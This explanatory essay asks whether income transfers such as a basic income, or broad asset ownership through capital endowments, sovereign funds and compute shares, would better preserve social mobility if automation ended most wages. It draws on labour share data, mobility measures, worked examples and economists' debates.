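# Income Transfers or Asset Ownership: Which Better Preserves Social Mobility If Automation Ends Most Wages?

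## What is being compared, and what does mobility mean without wages?

Most households live on wages. If machines did most paid work, that income would disappear, and what the economy produced would go mainly to the owners of machines, software, land and companies. Economists and politicians have proposed two broad responses. A government could pay everyone an income, or it could arrange for ordinary people to own some of the capital. Either might keep people out of poverty. It is harder to say which would better preserve social mobility, the chance that a family's economic position changes over time, and which would better stop economic and political power from concentrating in a few hands.

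### Who gets the income now

Economists split national income into a labour share, which goes to people for their work as wages, salaries and benefits, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets as profits, dividends, interest and rent. The split is approximate because a plumber who owns her own firm earns both kinds of income, and the national accounts contain items, such as depreciation and taxes on production, that belong to neither share.

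In the third quarter of 2026, employee compensation made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income (the total income from production in the country), according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) uses a different measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, and puts the labour share at 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

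Most of the decline in labor's share of US national income came before chatbots could write code. In a speech reported in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. A chart accompanying *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54 and 57 percent from 2010 on.

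Wages have not collapsed either. Real hourly compensation, meaning pay and benefits after inflation, rose 0.7 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though profits grew faster. The job market did look soft in November 2026. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, though unemployment fell to 4 percent. A world without wages is still a hypothesis, and the comparison between transfers and ownership depends on it.

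The labour share can fall a long way while pay holds steady. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) model a scenario in which AI makes US output 35 percent larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, and the richest fifth of households receive all of the extra as owners of capital. Suppose workers would have received 60 of every 100 dollars without AI. With AI they receive the same 60 out of 135, so the labour share falls to 44 percent. Employment falls by only about 6 percent in this scenario, the most drastic of the paper's four, so the end of most wages would be a much larger change than the one they modelled.

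A rising capital share usually means more inequality, because fewer people own capital than work. The standard measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. It equals the average income gap between every possible pair of people, divided by twice the mean income. Five people with incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $100,000 have an average gap of $40,000 and a mean income of $40,000, so their Gini coefficient is 40/80, or 0.5. If the richest and the poorest swapped places, the coefficient would still be 0.5, even though one person's income would have risen by $90,000 and another's would have fallen by the same amount. A policy can therefore reduce inequality without increasing mobility, or vice versa.

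### What the citizen would hold

The proposed remedies differ most plainly in what a person has in hand once the law has passed.

Under a universal basic income (UBI), the state pays her and everyone else a regular sum without conditions. This is a transfer, a payment that gives her income but no asset. Dynan and colleagues use $15,000 a year as an illustration, which is $1,250 a month and slightly below the US poverty line for a single person. She can spend or save the money, but she cannot sell the right to receive it, and next year's payment depends on the legislature in office then.

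A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that the state owns. The state may use the returns to pay dividends or fund public services, but citizens who move abroad cannot take a share of the fund with them.

A capital endowment, also known as universal basic capital, gives each person assets of their own. In one version that Dynan and colleagues describe, everyone receives shares in a broad index fund (a fund that holds a small piece of nearly every listed company) on reaching adulthood. An eighteen-year-old could keep the shares, or sell them to buy a van and start a delivery business. The shares are a saleable asset, meaning that their owner may legally sell them or pledge them for a loan. Dynan and colleagues also describe a much more restrictive version, in which people hold notional claims on a sovereign wealth fund, may not trade or pledge them, and must convert them into a pension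 in old age. Politicians could call either version "ownership", so voters can't tell from the word alone whether they would be free to sell the assets or borrow against them.

The newest idea is a compute share, which entitles a person to an amount of AI computing power, the chip time that AI systems need to run. It resembles a monthly phone data allowance, except that the holder could resell what she didn't use. A bookkeeper might use hers to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to keep the accounts of local shops. Her neighbour might sell his to a drug company and live on the proceeds.

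The categories overlap in practice. A sovereign fund that pays an equal dividend feels much like a small UBI to recipients, and a compute share that everyone immediately sells for cash is close to one too. These arrangements differ much more in how much control they give holders than in how much money they provide.

### Living better than one's parents, and changing places with others

Absolute mobility means living better than one's parents did. Relative mobility is how far a person's rank in income or wealth can differ from their parents' rank. If an economy and every income in it double, all the children experience absolute mobility, but nobody changes rank.

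Relative and absolute mobility are more independent than one might guess. Equitable Growth's *The American Dream is less of a reality today* explains that relative mobility is zero-sum, since each child who moves up in rank pushes others down. Norwegian children are about 25 percent more likely than American children to end up at a substantially higher or lower rank than their parents, but the article's simulations found that relative mobility has little effect on how many children out-earn their parents. With enough growth, an automated economy might deliver absolute mobility fairly easily, because even a modest payment could leave most people richer than their parents, but that growth would not increase relative mobility in the same way.

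There is also a difference between income, which is a flow of money over a year, and wealth, which is the stock of what a person owns minus debts. A newly qualified surgeon may stand near the top by income and, with student loans outstanding, near the bottom by wealth. Wages are what allow those two rankings to come apart. Write a household's yearly income as

*y = w + rK + T*

where *w* is wages, *K* is the capital it owns, *r* is the return on that capital and *T* is any transfer. Set *w* to zero and give everyone the same *T*, and the order of incomes depends entirely on *rK*. Three households with capital incomes of nothing, $10,000 and $100,000 would have $15,000, $25,000 and $115,000 after a $15,000 UBI. The gaps have shrunk in proportion, and the order is untouched. An equal gift of shares that yielded $15,000 a year would produce exactly the same three numbers on the first day. If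 ownership does more for mobility than a transfer, the advantage has to come from what people do with the shares afterwards, or from who can take them away.

Economists measure how strongly economic position is inherited by calculating persistence, the correlation between parents' and children's positions. For example, if five families' parents are ranked from 1, the poorest, to 5, and their children rank in the same order, persistence is 1. If the children of families 1 to 5 instead rank 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5, persistence is 0.5. The poorest family's child has reached the middle, while the richest family's child is still at the top. If parents' ranks did not help predict their children's, persistence would be 0. Researchers call this number the rank-rank slope when they calculate it from a whole population's income ranks.

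A close relative, and the more common measure, is the intergenerational elasticity. Researchers fit a straight line to the logarithms of income,

*log(child's income) = a + β × log(parent's income) + error*

and β is the elasticity. At 0.5, a parental income 10 percent higher goes with a child's income about 5 percent higher. A weakness of both measures, which *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Estimation of Upward Rank Mobility Curves* (2025) sets out to repair, is that they capture how much movement there is and not whether it goes up or down.

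The latest American estimate of the elasticity between parents' and children's incomes averages 0.64, compared with 0.43 by the usual method. It comes from Puerta-Cuartas (2026), *Identification and Estimation of Intergenerational Income Mobility Measures*, which used a long-running household survey to study people born between 1954 and 1977. The usual method averages each person's income over a few years in mid-life, but a few years represent a career poorly, and parents and children often appear in the data at different ages. Puerta-Cuartas instead reconstructed incomes from age 25 to 55, using machine learning to predict the missing years from people's characteristics. If one father earned twice as much as another, his child would be expected to earn about 35 percent more than the other's on the usual estimate, and about 56 percent more on the new one. The new method assumes that, among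 people with similar characteristics, missing incomes do not differ systematically from observed ones. That may not hold, though other studies that followed incomes for longer also found values above 0.6.

The elasticity needs careful interpretation when transfers are involved, because a transfer can lower it without changing any child's income rank. Puerta-Cuartas notes that the correlation between parents' and children's incomes equals the elasticity multiplied by the spread of parents' incomes and divided by the spread of children's (both in logarithms). If a new benefit halved every proportional income gap among the children but kept their ranking the same, the elasticity would halve and the correlation would not change.

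Rank-based measures avoid that problem. Estimates from the mid-2010s put the rank-rank slope at about 0.38 in the United States and 0.22 in Norway. Two children whose parents stood 50 percentiles apart would, on average, finish about 19 percentiles apart in the United States and 11 in Norway, so narrower pay gaps don't fully explain the Nordic advantage.

How much the welfare state contributes to Nordic mobility is less clear. According to the World Economic Forum's *The US vs Denmark* (2016), income mobility in Denmark is about the same as in the United States before taxes and transfers, and much greater after them. This is decent evidence that transfers help, but the comparison uses elasticities, so some of the Danish gain may reflect a narrower spread of incomes rather than more movement between ranks. Nordic mobility has also declined. Ahrsjö, Karadakic and Rasmussen (2023) found that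 the link between parents' and children's income ranks strengthened in Sweden, Denmark and Norway for people born between 1951 and 1979. The father-son link held steady while the correlations for mothers and daughters rose, probably because more women had careers whose pay could reflect their family background. All of these numbers come from societies where most adults work for pay, and nobody knows what they would be if most adults did not.

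### The ways up that remain

Earnings have been the main route upward because nearly everyone is born with some capacity to work, and nobody has to buy it from a previous owner. A poor family's child who learned a scarce skill could sell it for far more than her parents ever earned, and it was in employers' own interest to pay her. Rich parents can buy tutoring and contacts, which is part of why the persistence of income across generations is well above zero, but they cannot leave their children a salary. Wages have also been the source of first savings for people who start with nothing.

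Without wages, people could still change their economic position through inheritance, saving, investment luck or marriage, but most of these routes are narrow. Inheritance mainly preserves the existing order, unless an estate is split among many heirs or the heirs manage it badly. Saving works for people who have income to spare, and Dynan and colleagues point out that the owners at the top generally save at high rates already. Investment luck does change who is ahead, but the gains depend on how much a person already owns, so a stock that doubles adds $1,000 to a $1,000 holding and $1 million to a $1 million holding. Marriage can lift a person a long way if rich and poor still meet, and work and university are two of the places where they now do.

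The remaining route is political redistribution, the only one that a society can deliberately widen, for example by taxing estates or handing out shares. Whether a legislature does so depends on how much political influence people without capital still have, so mobility is hard to judge separately from the distribution of power.

### What counts as concentrated power

Power has no standard measure like the Gini coefficient, but one can observe some of it by looking at who votes company shares. People who invest in an index fund receive the dividends, but the fund's manager usually casts the votes, so a population could own half the stock market through such funds and have no say in any boardroom. In a sovereign wealth fund, a ministry or an appointed board votes the shares. Dynan and colleagues worry that a fund that starts as a passive investor might not remain one.

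The comparison can also include who sets taxes, who decides where public revenue goes, and whether voters can remove those people. A system in which parliament must approve each year's payments differs from a fund whose directors set the dividend themselves, even when the payments are the same size.

Another point of comparison is who can withdraw something that others need. A landlord can end a lease, a computing company can cut off a customer, and a government can stop a benefit. How much power this gives them depends on whether the other side has another supplier and how long it can hold out. Workers have had this kind of power too, because they can stop production by striking, but people who live on a UBI could not stop production by staying at home. Dynan and colleagues expect that owners who took a much larger share of national income would also gain political power. The loss of the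 strike would add to that shift.

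## What happens to mobility if wages collapse and nothing is done?

If wages collapsed and governments changed nothing, families would mostly keep their economic rank, and the gaps between them would widen. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, makes the fullest case for this. In 2013, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn more on what they save, so wealth concentrates from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks it up. Trammell and Patel think this argument, though wrong about the past, probably holds for the future.

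### Why saving by the rich has helped workers

Capital and labour have been complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer, but the owner of a workshop full of idle hammers would pay well for another carpenter. So when rich people's savings added to the stock of equipment, each machine earned its owner a little less and each worker earned a little more. This limited how much inequality the accumulation of capital could cause, though inequality could still grow for other reasons.

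The strength of the correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of equipment, firms respond by using σ percent more equipment per worker. In the standard model, where σ is constant,

*capital income / wages = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)*

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *c* depends on technology. Suppose capital takes 40 of every 100 dollars, workers take 60, and the amount of capital per worker then doubles. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 25 percent. If σ is 2, it rises to about 49 percent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. That puts the past on the low side of 1.

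Full automation would push σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, above 1. If robots can build, run and repair other robots, extra capital no longer needs extra workers. With σ at 2, wages would still rise as capital accumulated, but more slowly than capital owners' income. With perfect substitutes, where a robot can replace a person in any job, another dollar of investment would add nothing to wages. Saving that once raised the carpenter's pay would raise only the saver's own income, and Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to approach 100 percent.

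### Who would own the machines

If wages collapsed, income would come mainly from capital, and few Americans own much of it. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42 percent held no shares. In 2023, the wealthiest 1 percent held 54 percent of the listed shares owned by American households, and the bottom half held 1 percent.

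If every dollar of wealth earned the same return, the end of wages would raise the income Gini to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the poorer half of Americans keep about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own home, and a modest house doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy. Much of a city house's price comes from being near other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less. Companies would gain the most value, so Trammell and Patel think the income Gini could settle at perhaps 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

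### How the gaps would grow

People save at different rates and earn different returns. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 10 percent a year and saves four-fifths of that return, while another has $1 million, earns 8 percent and saves half. The first fortune grows by 8 percent a year and the second by 4 percent. After thirty years they are worth about $101 million and $3.2 million, so the first family has 31 times as much as the second, up from 10 times.

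Poorer families could in principle overtake richer ones by saving more, since Trammell and Patel expect persistent savers to end up richest whoever they are, but it would be slow. Suppose a family with $100,000 reinvested its entire 8 percent return, while a family with $10 million earned the same rate and reinvested half. The poorer family would catch up after about 122 years, and it would have nothing to live on in the meantime. A family with no assets could not catch up this way because it would have no returns to reinvest.

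The difference between 10 and 8 percent in the first example is a return gap, the extra return rich households earn on each dollar invested. Large investors can spread the cost of good advice over more money, and they can invest in young private companies that aren't open to ordinary savers. The share of US corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent at the time of the essay. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to intangible assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders struggle to value and which can lose value if a company describes them too openly. Small savers can't investigate such a company before investing the way a big fund can.

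Trammell has since sounded less worried about this part of the argument. In Patel's June 2026 interview with him and the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, he pointed out that private firms still made up well under 20 percent of the total market value of American companies, excluding the smallest ones. He guessed that broad investing would keep getting easier over the long run. The return gap might therefore narrow, though Trammell and Patel doubt it would ever disappear.

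*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) suggests how wages now limit the concentration of wealth. Its simulated households differ in how well they invest, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and 92 percent of any advantage carries over to the next year. A household that beats the average by 5 points today can therefore expect to beat it by about 2 points a decade from now. With no government intervention, the richest 1 percent end up with about 24 percent of the wealth. Wage earners who save and buy shares keep wealth from concentrating further, so an economy without wages would lose that limit. The simulation also replaces people who die with newcomers who have little wealth, which is roughly the opposite of inheritance and probably makes its fortunes less durable than real ones.

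Even if better financial technology gradually closed the return gap, the ground that ordinary households lost in the meantime would stay lost. Suppose that workers and capitalists all live on their investments and spend the same fraction of their wealth each year, but workers earn less on each dollar. If the gap shrinks at a steady speed, workers' spending relative to capitalists' eventually settles at this fraction of its present level:

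*exp(−gap/speed)*

The formula adds up yearly losses. With a gap of 2 percent, workers fall behind by about 2 percent in the first year. If the gap shrinks by 2.5 percent of its own size each year, they fall behind by slightly less each year after that. In logarithms, the losses sum to 0.02/0.025, or 0.8, and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45. Workers' spending relative to capitalists' therefore ends at about 45 percent of its present level, and stays there after the gap has closed. A starting gap of 1 percent would leave it at 67 percent. A permanent gap of 2 percent would halve workers' relative spending about every 35 years.

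This can happen while everyone gets richer. A capitalist household might now spend $300,000 a year and a worker household $60,000. If the capitalist's spending eventually rises tenfold, to $3 million, the worker's would reach about $270,000 in the 45 percent case. The worker's children would have absolute mobility that few families have known, but they would be much further below the capitalist's children than their parents were below the capitalist.

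In practice, workers and capitalists overlap. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, object to models that separate them because people with the highest pay typically also earn a lot from capital. A software engineer with fifteen years of company stock would enter an automated economy as an owner, while the people shut out would include children of poor families who might have become software engineers.

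### What would decide a child's place

Most people who now build up wealth do it by saving part of their pay when young and living on the proceeds when old. Trammell and Patel argue that this would no longer be possible if wages collapsed. Young people would have nothing to save until their parents gave or left them something, and they could wait a long time for it if lives grew longer. A person might be many times richer in her last two or three decades than she had been before.

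The second loss would be the chance to get rich by starting a company or joining one early. Founders and early employees often hold a large part of a new company while it grows fastest. This increases inequality within their generation, but it also keeps the largest new fortunes from going entirely to the people who hold the largest old ones. Trammell and Patel call this "wealth churn". They expect it to stop when machines become the entrepreneurs, because the profits from a machine's good idea would go to whoever owned the machine. Talent for investing would also matter less once everyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice.

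That leaves inheritance. In their account, a child's eventual wealth would depend on two things, the parents' wealth per child and the fraction of it that they pass on. In logarithms,

*log(child's wealth) = log(parents' wealth per child) + log(fraction passed on)*

which has the same form as the equation for the intergenerational elasticity, with β equal to 1 if rich and poor parents pass on similar fractions. If richer parents passed on more, β would exceed 1 and family fortunes would spread apart at each generation. Puerta-Cuartas's high estimate for American incomes today is 0.64.

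Families could still change rank under this rule. A couple with $4 million and four children might spend half and leave each child $500,000, while a frugal couple with $1 million leaves it all to an only child, who then ranks above the other four. But such moves depend on how many siblings a child has and how much the parents spend, neither of which the child controls. Trammell and Patel add that a family that spent its capital could never recover, since no later generation could earn it back. They advise anyone who isn't already rich to get into private AI firms and take unusually large risks, which will probably end in ruin.

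Spendthrift heirs have broken up many fortunes, and in the interview Trammell said they are much of the reason determined accumulators have never taken over the economy. Even careful heirs used to have trouble keeping pace with the economy. Patel suggested that the Rockefellers' descendants would be trillionaires if their wealth had grown as fast as the economy, which was hard to arrange before index funds existed. Index funds, the usual vehicle in plans to give ordinary people capital, would also protect a dynasty from its own bad investments. Family trusts would protect it from extravagance, because they can pay heirs an income without letting them spend the principal.

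The country someone is born in would also matter more. Poor countries have been able to catch up by combining imported equipment with underused workers, and that advantage disappears if the equipment needs no workers. Trammell and Patel expect countries' incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital they start with. Natural resources would help a few poor countries, but they account for only about 5 percent of world income.

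### Would capital take everything?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share a long way but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. He points out that a σ above 1 implies only that capital's share rises as capital accumulates, not how far. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must accumulate without limit, which requires new investment to stay profitable forever.

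His main reason for doubt is obsolescence. Investors need perhaps 3 percent a year to make waiting worthwhile, and they must also recover what their machines lose in value. For AI hardware that loss could plausibly be 30 percent a year, mostly because the rapid progress that makes machines good at replacing people also makes next year's chips better. The next machine would then have to yield more than 33 percent a year, however many machines already existed. If the yield fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital taking 60 to 80 percent of income.

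This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share must go to zero, but a weaker reason to think mobility would survive. If capital income were divided among households as listed shares are now, the top 1 percent would receive about 38 percent of national income from capital alone if capital's share were 70 percent, and 54 percent if it were 100 percent. In the first case, the remaining 30 percent would still go to wages, and in an economy three times as large that would be more money than workers receive today. People could save from their wages and move up, though they would have further to climb.

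In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones also reached a capital share below 100 percent, but for a different reason. In their model, production consists of many tasks that complement one another, and machines take over more of them each year. The automated tasks become so cheap that spending shifts to the tasks people still do. For example, a household might spend $40 of every $100 on machine-made goods and $60 on care from other people. If the goods fall to a tenth of their price and the household buys four times as many, it spends $16 on them and has $84 left for care. When machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, capital's share in the model settles below 100 percent, even as those tasks dwindle towards none.

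Mobility then depends on whether people keep wanting things that only a person can provide. In Patel's interview, Imas described an experiment in which participants bid real money for an art print. They bid far more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When they were told there were 500 copies, they bid much less for the human-made print and the same amount as before for the AI one. Imas thinks this kind of preference could preserve many jobs, such as that of a doctor who delivers the diagnosis and comforts the patient while software does the rest. He also said that economists lack the data to know how many jobs it would preserve.

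Trammell agrees that labour's share could go either way but expects it to fall. He imagines a medieval Mongolian economist predicting that people will soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they want and will spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, people bought new kinds of goods, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. If Imas is right, mobility would have a better chance than the size of labour's share alone would indicate. A poor family's child can be as good a nurse or teacher as a rich family's, and parents can't bequeath skill with patients or pupils as they can wealth, though the best-paying customers for such work would mostly be owners of capital.

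### Would the owners keep what they own?

Trammell and Patel's forecast also depends on today's property claims surviving the transition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks they probably would not. He grants that inequality would grow without bound if people kept respecting property at any scale, humans remained the main owners of capital, and they could still manage it sensibly among far more capable machines. He finds those assumptions much less believable than the arithmetic. If AI systems could own property, for example, those instructed to seek the highest returns would end up with most of it, and a family's rank among humans would reflect only its part of a shrinking human share of property.

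He is also impatient with Albrecht's reply, because Albrecht asks how easily capital replaces labour in a scenario that begins with labour already replaced. The objection is fair once labour has been replaced, but Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before that, when some people could still build their first savings from wages.

A breakdown of property rights could help or hurt the poor. A democratic majority might confiscate the largest fortunes and distribute them, which would change families' relative positions more than any market could. Or a small group that controlled the machines might take everyone's shares, including the few that ordinary people owned. Mowshowitz expects heavy redistribution if voters keep real control, and otherwise expects whoever holds power to keep it.

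Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital, though they admit that owners could move their investments abroad. They think voters could keep political power because it can rest on the ability to cause harm as well as the ability to produce, and AI might spread the ability to cause harm widely even as it took away the ability to produce. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied in a comment on their essay that the weapons they have in mind, such as engineered viruses, threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government that did feel threatened would have a reason to want fewer people at large.

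Mowshowitz doubts that inequality in itself would matter much to someone with $10 million a year and a stable government, though he accepts that people have good reason to fear wealth that turns into power. He expects people without capital to have no leverage left, so anything they received would be charity from the state or private donors. This charity would cost very little relative to the economy's wealth, and a very small tax would cover it if somebody could still enforce one.

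## Is owning an asset better than receiving a payment of equal value?

A promise of $10,000 a year forever is worth $200,000 to someone who discounts future money at 5 percent a year, because $200,000 invested at 5 percent yields $10,000 a year without shrinking. Someone who holds the promise can have $200,000 now by borrowing it and using the payments to cover the interest. In *Redesigning Distribution* (Ackerman, Alstott and Van Parijs, 2003), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a leading advocate of basic income, sees no fundamental difference between giving people money once in a lifetime, once a year or once a week, as long as they can borrow and save.

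Supporters of universal basic capital often see a deeper difference between owning assets and receiving payments. Berggruen and Gardels argue in *Universal Basic Capital* that a UBI leaves in place the process that concentrates wealth, while wider ownership changes it. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) formally compared the two policies, including in an economy where machines can do every essential task. They found that taxing capital income and paying out the revenue equally can produce the same after-tax distribution of income as spreading the capital itself. A 100 percent tax would give everyone the same income, as equal ownership would, but a few people would still own all the capital.

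### Where the equivalence fails

A legislature can repeal a payment. If there were a 3 percent chance each year of permanent repeal, the promise of $10,000 a year would be worth about $121,000 instead of $200,000. Governments can also confiscate shares, so an asset is safer only to the extent that taking property is politically harder than cutting a benefit.

A payment can also lose value relative to incomes without being repealed. In an economy that grows by 5 percent a year, a fixed $10,000 payment falls by more than three-quarters relative to average income within thirty years. Shares keep up automatically because dividends grow along with the capital. A legislature could tie the payment to total capital income, but Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases. Those owners would also have reason to move their capital abroad or understate its value. Growiec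 and colleagues suggest that there would be less to gain from such tactics if the public already held the shares.

To turn $10,000 a year into $200,000 in hand, a recipient must borrow from a lender who can seize the payments if the recipient defaults, and most designs for a basic income would forbid that. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares such a rule to the American law that stops people from borrowing against their Social Security pensions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could replace most human work.) The rule keeps people from signing away their future income, but it also prevents them from ever using the money all at once.

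Assets have weaknesses that regular payments don't. An owner can sell an asset, lose it to a swindler or invest all of it in a company that fails, whereas someone who gambles away June's basic income gets another payment in July. A one-time grant of assets also misses people born after it. If a government distributed shares in 2030, a child born in 2031 would get some only if her parents had kept theirs and chose to pass them on. To include her, the government would have to repeat the grant for every new generation, which would require a steady source of money, just as a UBI does.

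The law could protect owners by restricting what they may do with their assets. Growiec and colleagues say that people should not be able to transfer their universal basic capital or accumulate more of it, since otherwise its effect on inequality would collapse. But a share that nobody may sell, borrow against or add to is very close to a payment linked to profits. It would still keep pace with the economy, and it might be harder to abolish, but owners couldn't use it to raise money for, say, a delivery van.

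In practice, the asset and the payment are rarely of equal value. The Trump Accounts that Congress created in 2025 start with $1,000 per child, equivalent to an income of $50 a year at a 5 percent return.

### A worked example

The following example is an original illustration and leaves out most of what makes real economies complicated. Nobody earns wages. A household owns wealth *w*, the average household owns *m*, and all of them earn the same return *r* and save the same fraction *s* of their income. The state taxes capital income at a rate *t* and pays out the proceeds equally. After a year, the household's wealth is

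*w + s[(1 − t)rw + trm]*

Suppose assets return 10 percent a year, households save half their income, and a 20 percent tax on returns funds an equal dividend for everyone. If average wealth is $500,000, the dividend is $10,000 in the first year. A household with no wealth saves $5,000 of it. A household with $1 million earns $100,000, pays $20,000 in tax, receives the $10,000 dividend and saves half of the resulting $90,000. Its wealth grows by 4.5 percent that year, while average wealth grows by 5 percent. The gap between any two households, measured relative to average wealth, is multiplied by 1.04/1.05 each year, so 75 percent of it remains after thirty years. By then the household that started with nothing has about $540,000, and the one that started with $1 million has about $3.8 million. Without the tax and dividend, the first would still have nothing and the second would have about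 $4.3 million.

Now suppose the state replaces the annual tax with a 25 percent tax on every estate, once a generation, and divides the money equally among newborn children. If each family has one heir, a child starts with three-quarters of what her parents had plus a quarter of the average, so again 75 percent of every gap remains. By this measure the payment and the grant are equally good. But the annual payment gives a couple who own nothing something to live on from the first year, while the grant leaves them with no income and benefits only their child.

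A single grant narrows wealth gaps much less over time than the annual tax or the repeated estate levy. If the state takes 25 percent of everyone's wealth once and shares it out equally, the relative gaps immediately fall to 75 percent of their original size, then stay there because all fortunes grow at the same 5 percent rate. The annual tax or the repeated levy would reduce them to 56 percent after two generations and 42 percent after three.

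The payment narrows gaps in wealth only because people save half of it. A household that starts with nothing and spends every payment never builds any wealth. A grant of an asset provides wealth without requiring the recipient to save, but the recipient can still sell the asset and spend the proceeds. How often people do this is an empirical question.

James Meade, a British economist who later won the Nobel prize, showed why income from outside one's capital is so important. Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, wrote the yearly growth rate of a person's property as

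*k = S(E + VK)/K*

where *K* is the property, *V* its return, *S* the fraction of income saved and *E* earnings. For someone with little property and a wage, *E* is large compared with *K*, so even modest saving makes the property grow very fast in proportion. A multimillionaire's earnings hardly affect the rate. Take away *E* and the growth rate is simply *SV*, and the poor lose their one built-in advantage. A regular payment puts something back in the place of *E*. It may not be a perfect substitute, though. Meade thought it probable that people save less of a given income when they already have property to fall back on, and a guaranteed income for life might reduce the need to save in the same way.

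### From smaller gaps to changed places

In the example, the household that starts with more always finishes with more, so persistence is 1 even as the gaps close.

Families change rank only if something else moves them, such as luck with investments. Redistribution helps because luck too small to reverse the original gap may reverse a smaller one. Suppose redistribution shrinks each gap by a quarter every generation, and new luck keeps the overall spread of wealth steady. The correlation between parents' and children's wealth is then about 0.75. Without redistribution, each generation's luck adds to the inherited gaps, so the spread keeps growing and the correlation slowly rises towards 1.

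A persistence of 0.75 is still high. Lowering it to 0.38, the estimate for American income ranks in the mid-2010s, would take a tax on capital income of about 67 percent in the example, or a levy on estates of 62 percent. Wealth and income ranks aren't the same, but the comparison gives an idea of how much redistribution it might take to replace the mobility that wages now provide.

The example also assumes that everyone earns the same return. A household that reliably earns 12.5 percent keeps 10 percent after the tax, as much as the average household earns before it, so the tax no longer moves that household towards the average. The 25 percent levy on estates would not do so either. Differences in saving matter just as much. The tax also has no equalizing effect on someone who saves 62.5 percent of income instead of 50 percent, and if the richest families save 80 percent, the tax has to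 exceed 37.5 percent to stop them from drawing further ahead.

Such gaps in returns are not new. According to Meade, the wealthiest 5 percent of people in Britain owned 75 percent of personal wealth at the end of the 1950s, but 5 percent of the population received 92 percent of the income from that wealth.

In Wossnig's simulation, where differences in returns persist, a UBI funded by an income tax left the Gini coefficient for wealth close to 0.63, its level without any intervention. Wealth taxes cut it to about 0.15. The size of that drop depends on the model, which keeps the economy running at full capacity and ignores changes in share prices. Still, the simulation suggests that a government could pay people an income for decades without much affecting who owns the capital.

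### Control over the capital

Trammell and Ho argue that the proposals differ mainly in how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. They rank philanthropy lowest because it leaves citizens dependent on the owners' goodwill. A UBI gives citizens a little more control because they can still vote for the people who tax and regulate companies, though only companies that do business in their country. A sovereign wealth fund adds shareholder votes and keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens hold the shareholder votes and collect the dividends themselves.

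Trammell and Ho place a deliberately extreme idea at the top, in which each citizen owns some valuable machinery fitted with a "kill switch". Citizens could shut their machines down, much as workers can now withhold labour. Trammell and Ho mention the immense risks of building such switches into critical infrastructure, and offer the idea mainly to show what direct control would involve.

The ranking isn't strict. It allows for the possibility that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of small separate holdings would. This qualification is important because many plans for universal basic capital rely on index funds, whose managers usually cast the votes.

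Meade raised the worry behind the ranking in 1964, when he asked what would happen if automation made output per hour extremely high while nearly all of it went to a few property owners. He imagined a country of multimillionaires and their butlers, footmen and kitchen maids, and called it the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". A welfare state could prevent this by taxing the rich and topping up the incomes of the poor. But Meade objected that the steep tax rates required would discourage work, saving and risk-taking, and that property would remain concentrated even if incomes did not.

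He thought that concentrated property was harmful in itself. A person who owns property can live on it for a while and so defy an employer or an official, while a person without any must keep earning an income or qualifying for one. A UBI would meet part of this objection, since nobody has to qualify for it. But recipients with no savings would still depend on the next payment, and the state would decide how large it was.

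Meade preferred what he called a property-owning democracy, in which most citizens would have a moderate amount of capital and work would be more a matter of choice. One of his main proposals for achieving this was a tax on gifts and inheritances that would rise with the total a person had received over a lifetime. A rich person could reduce the tax by leaving small sums to people who had inherited little. Like the estate levy in the example, and unlike a single handout, the tax would spread wealth again in every generation.

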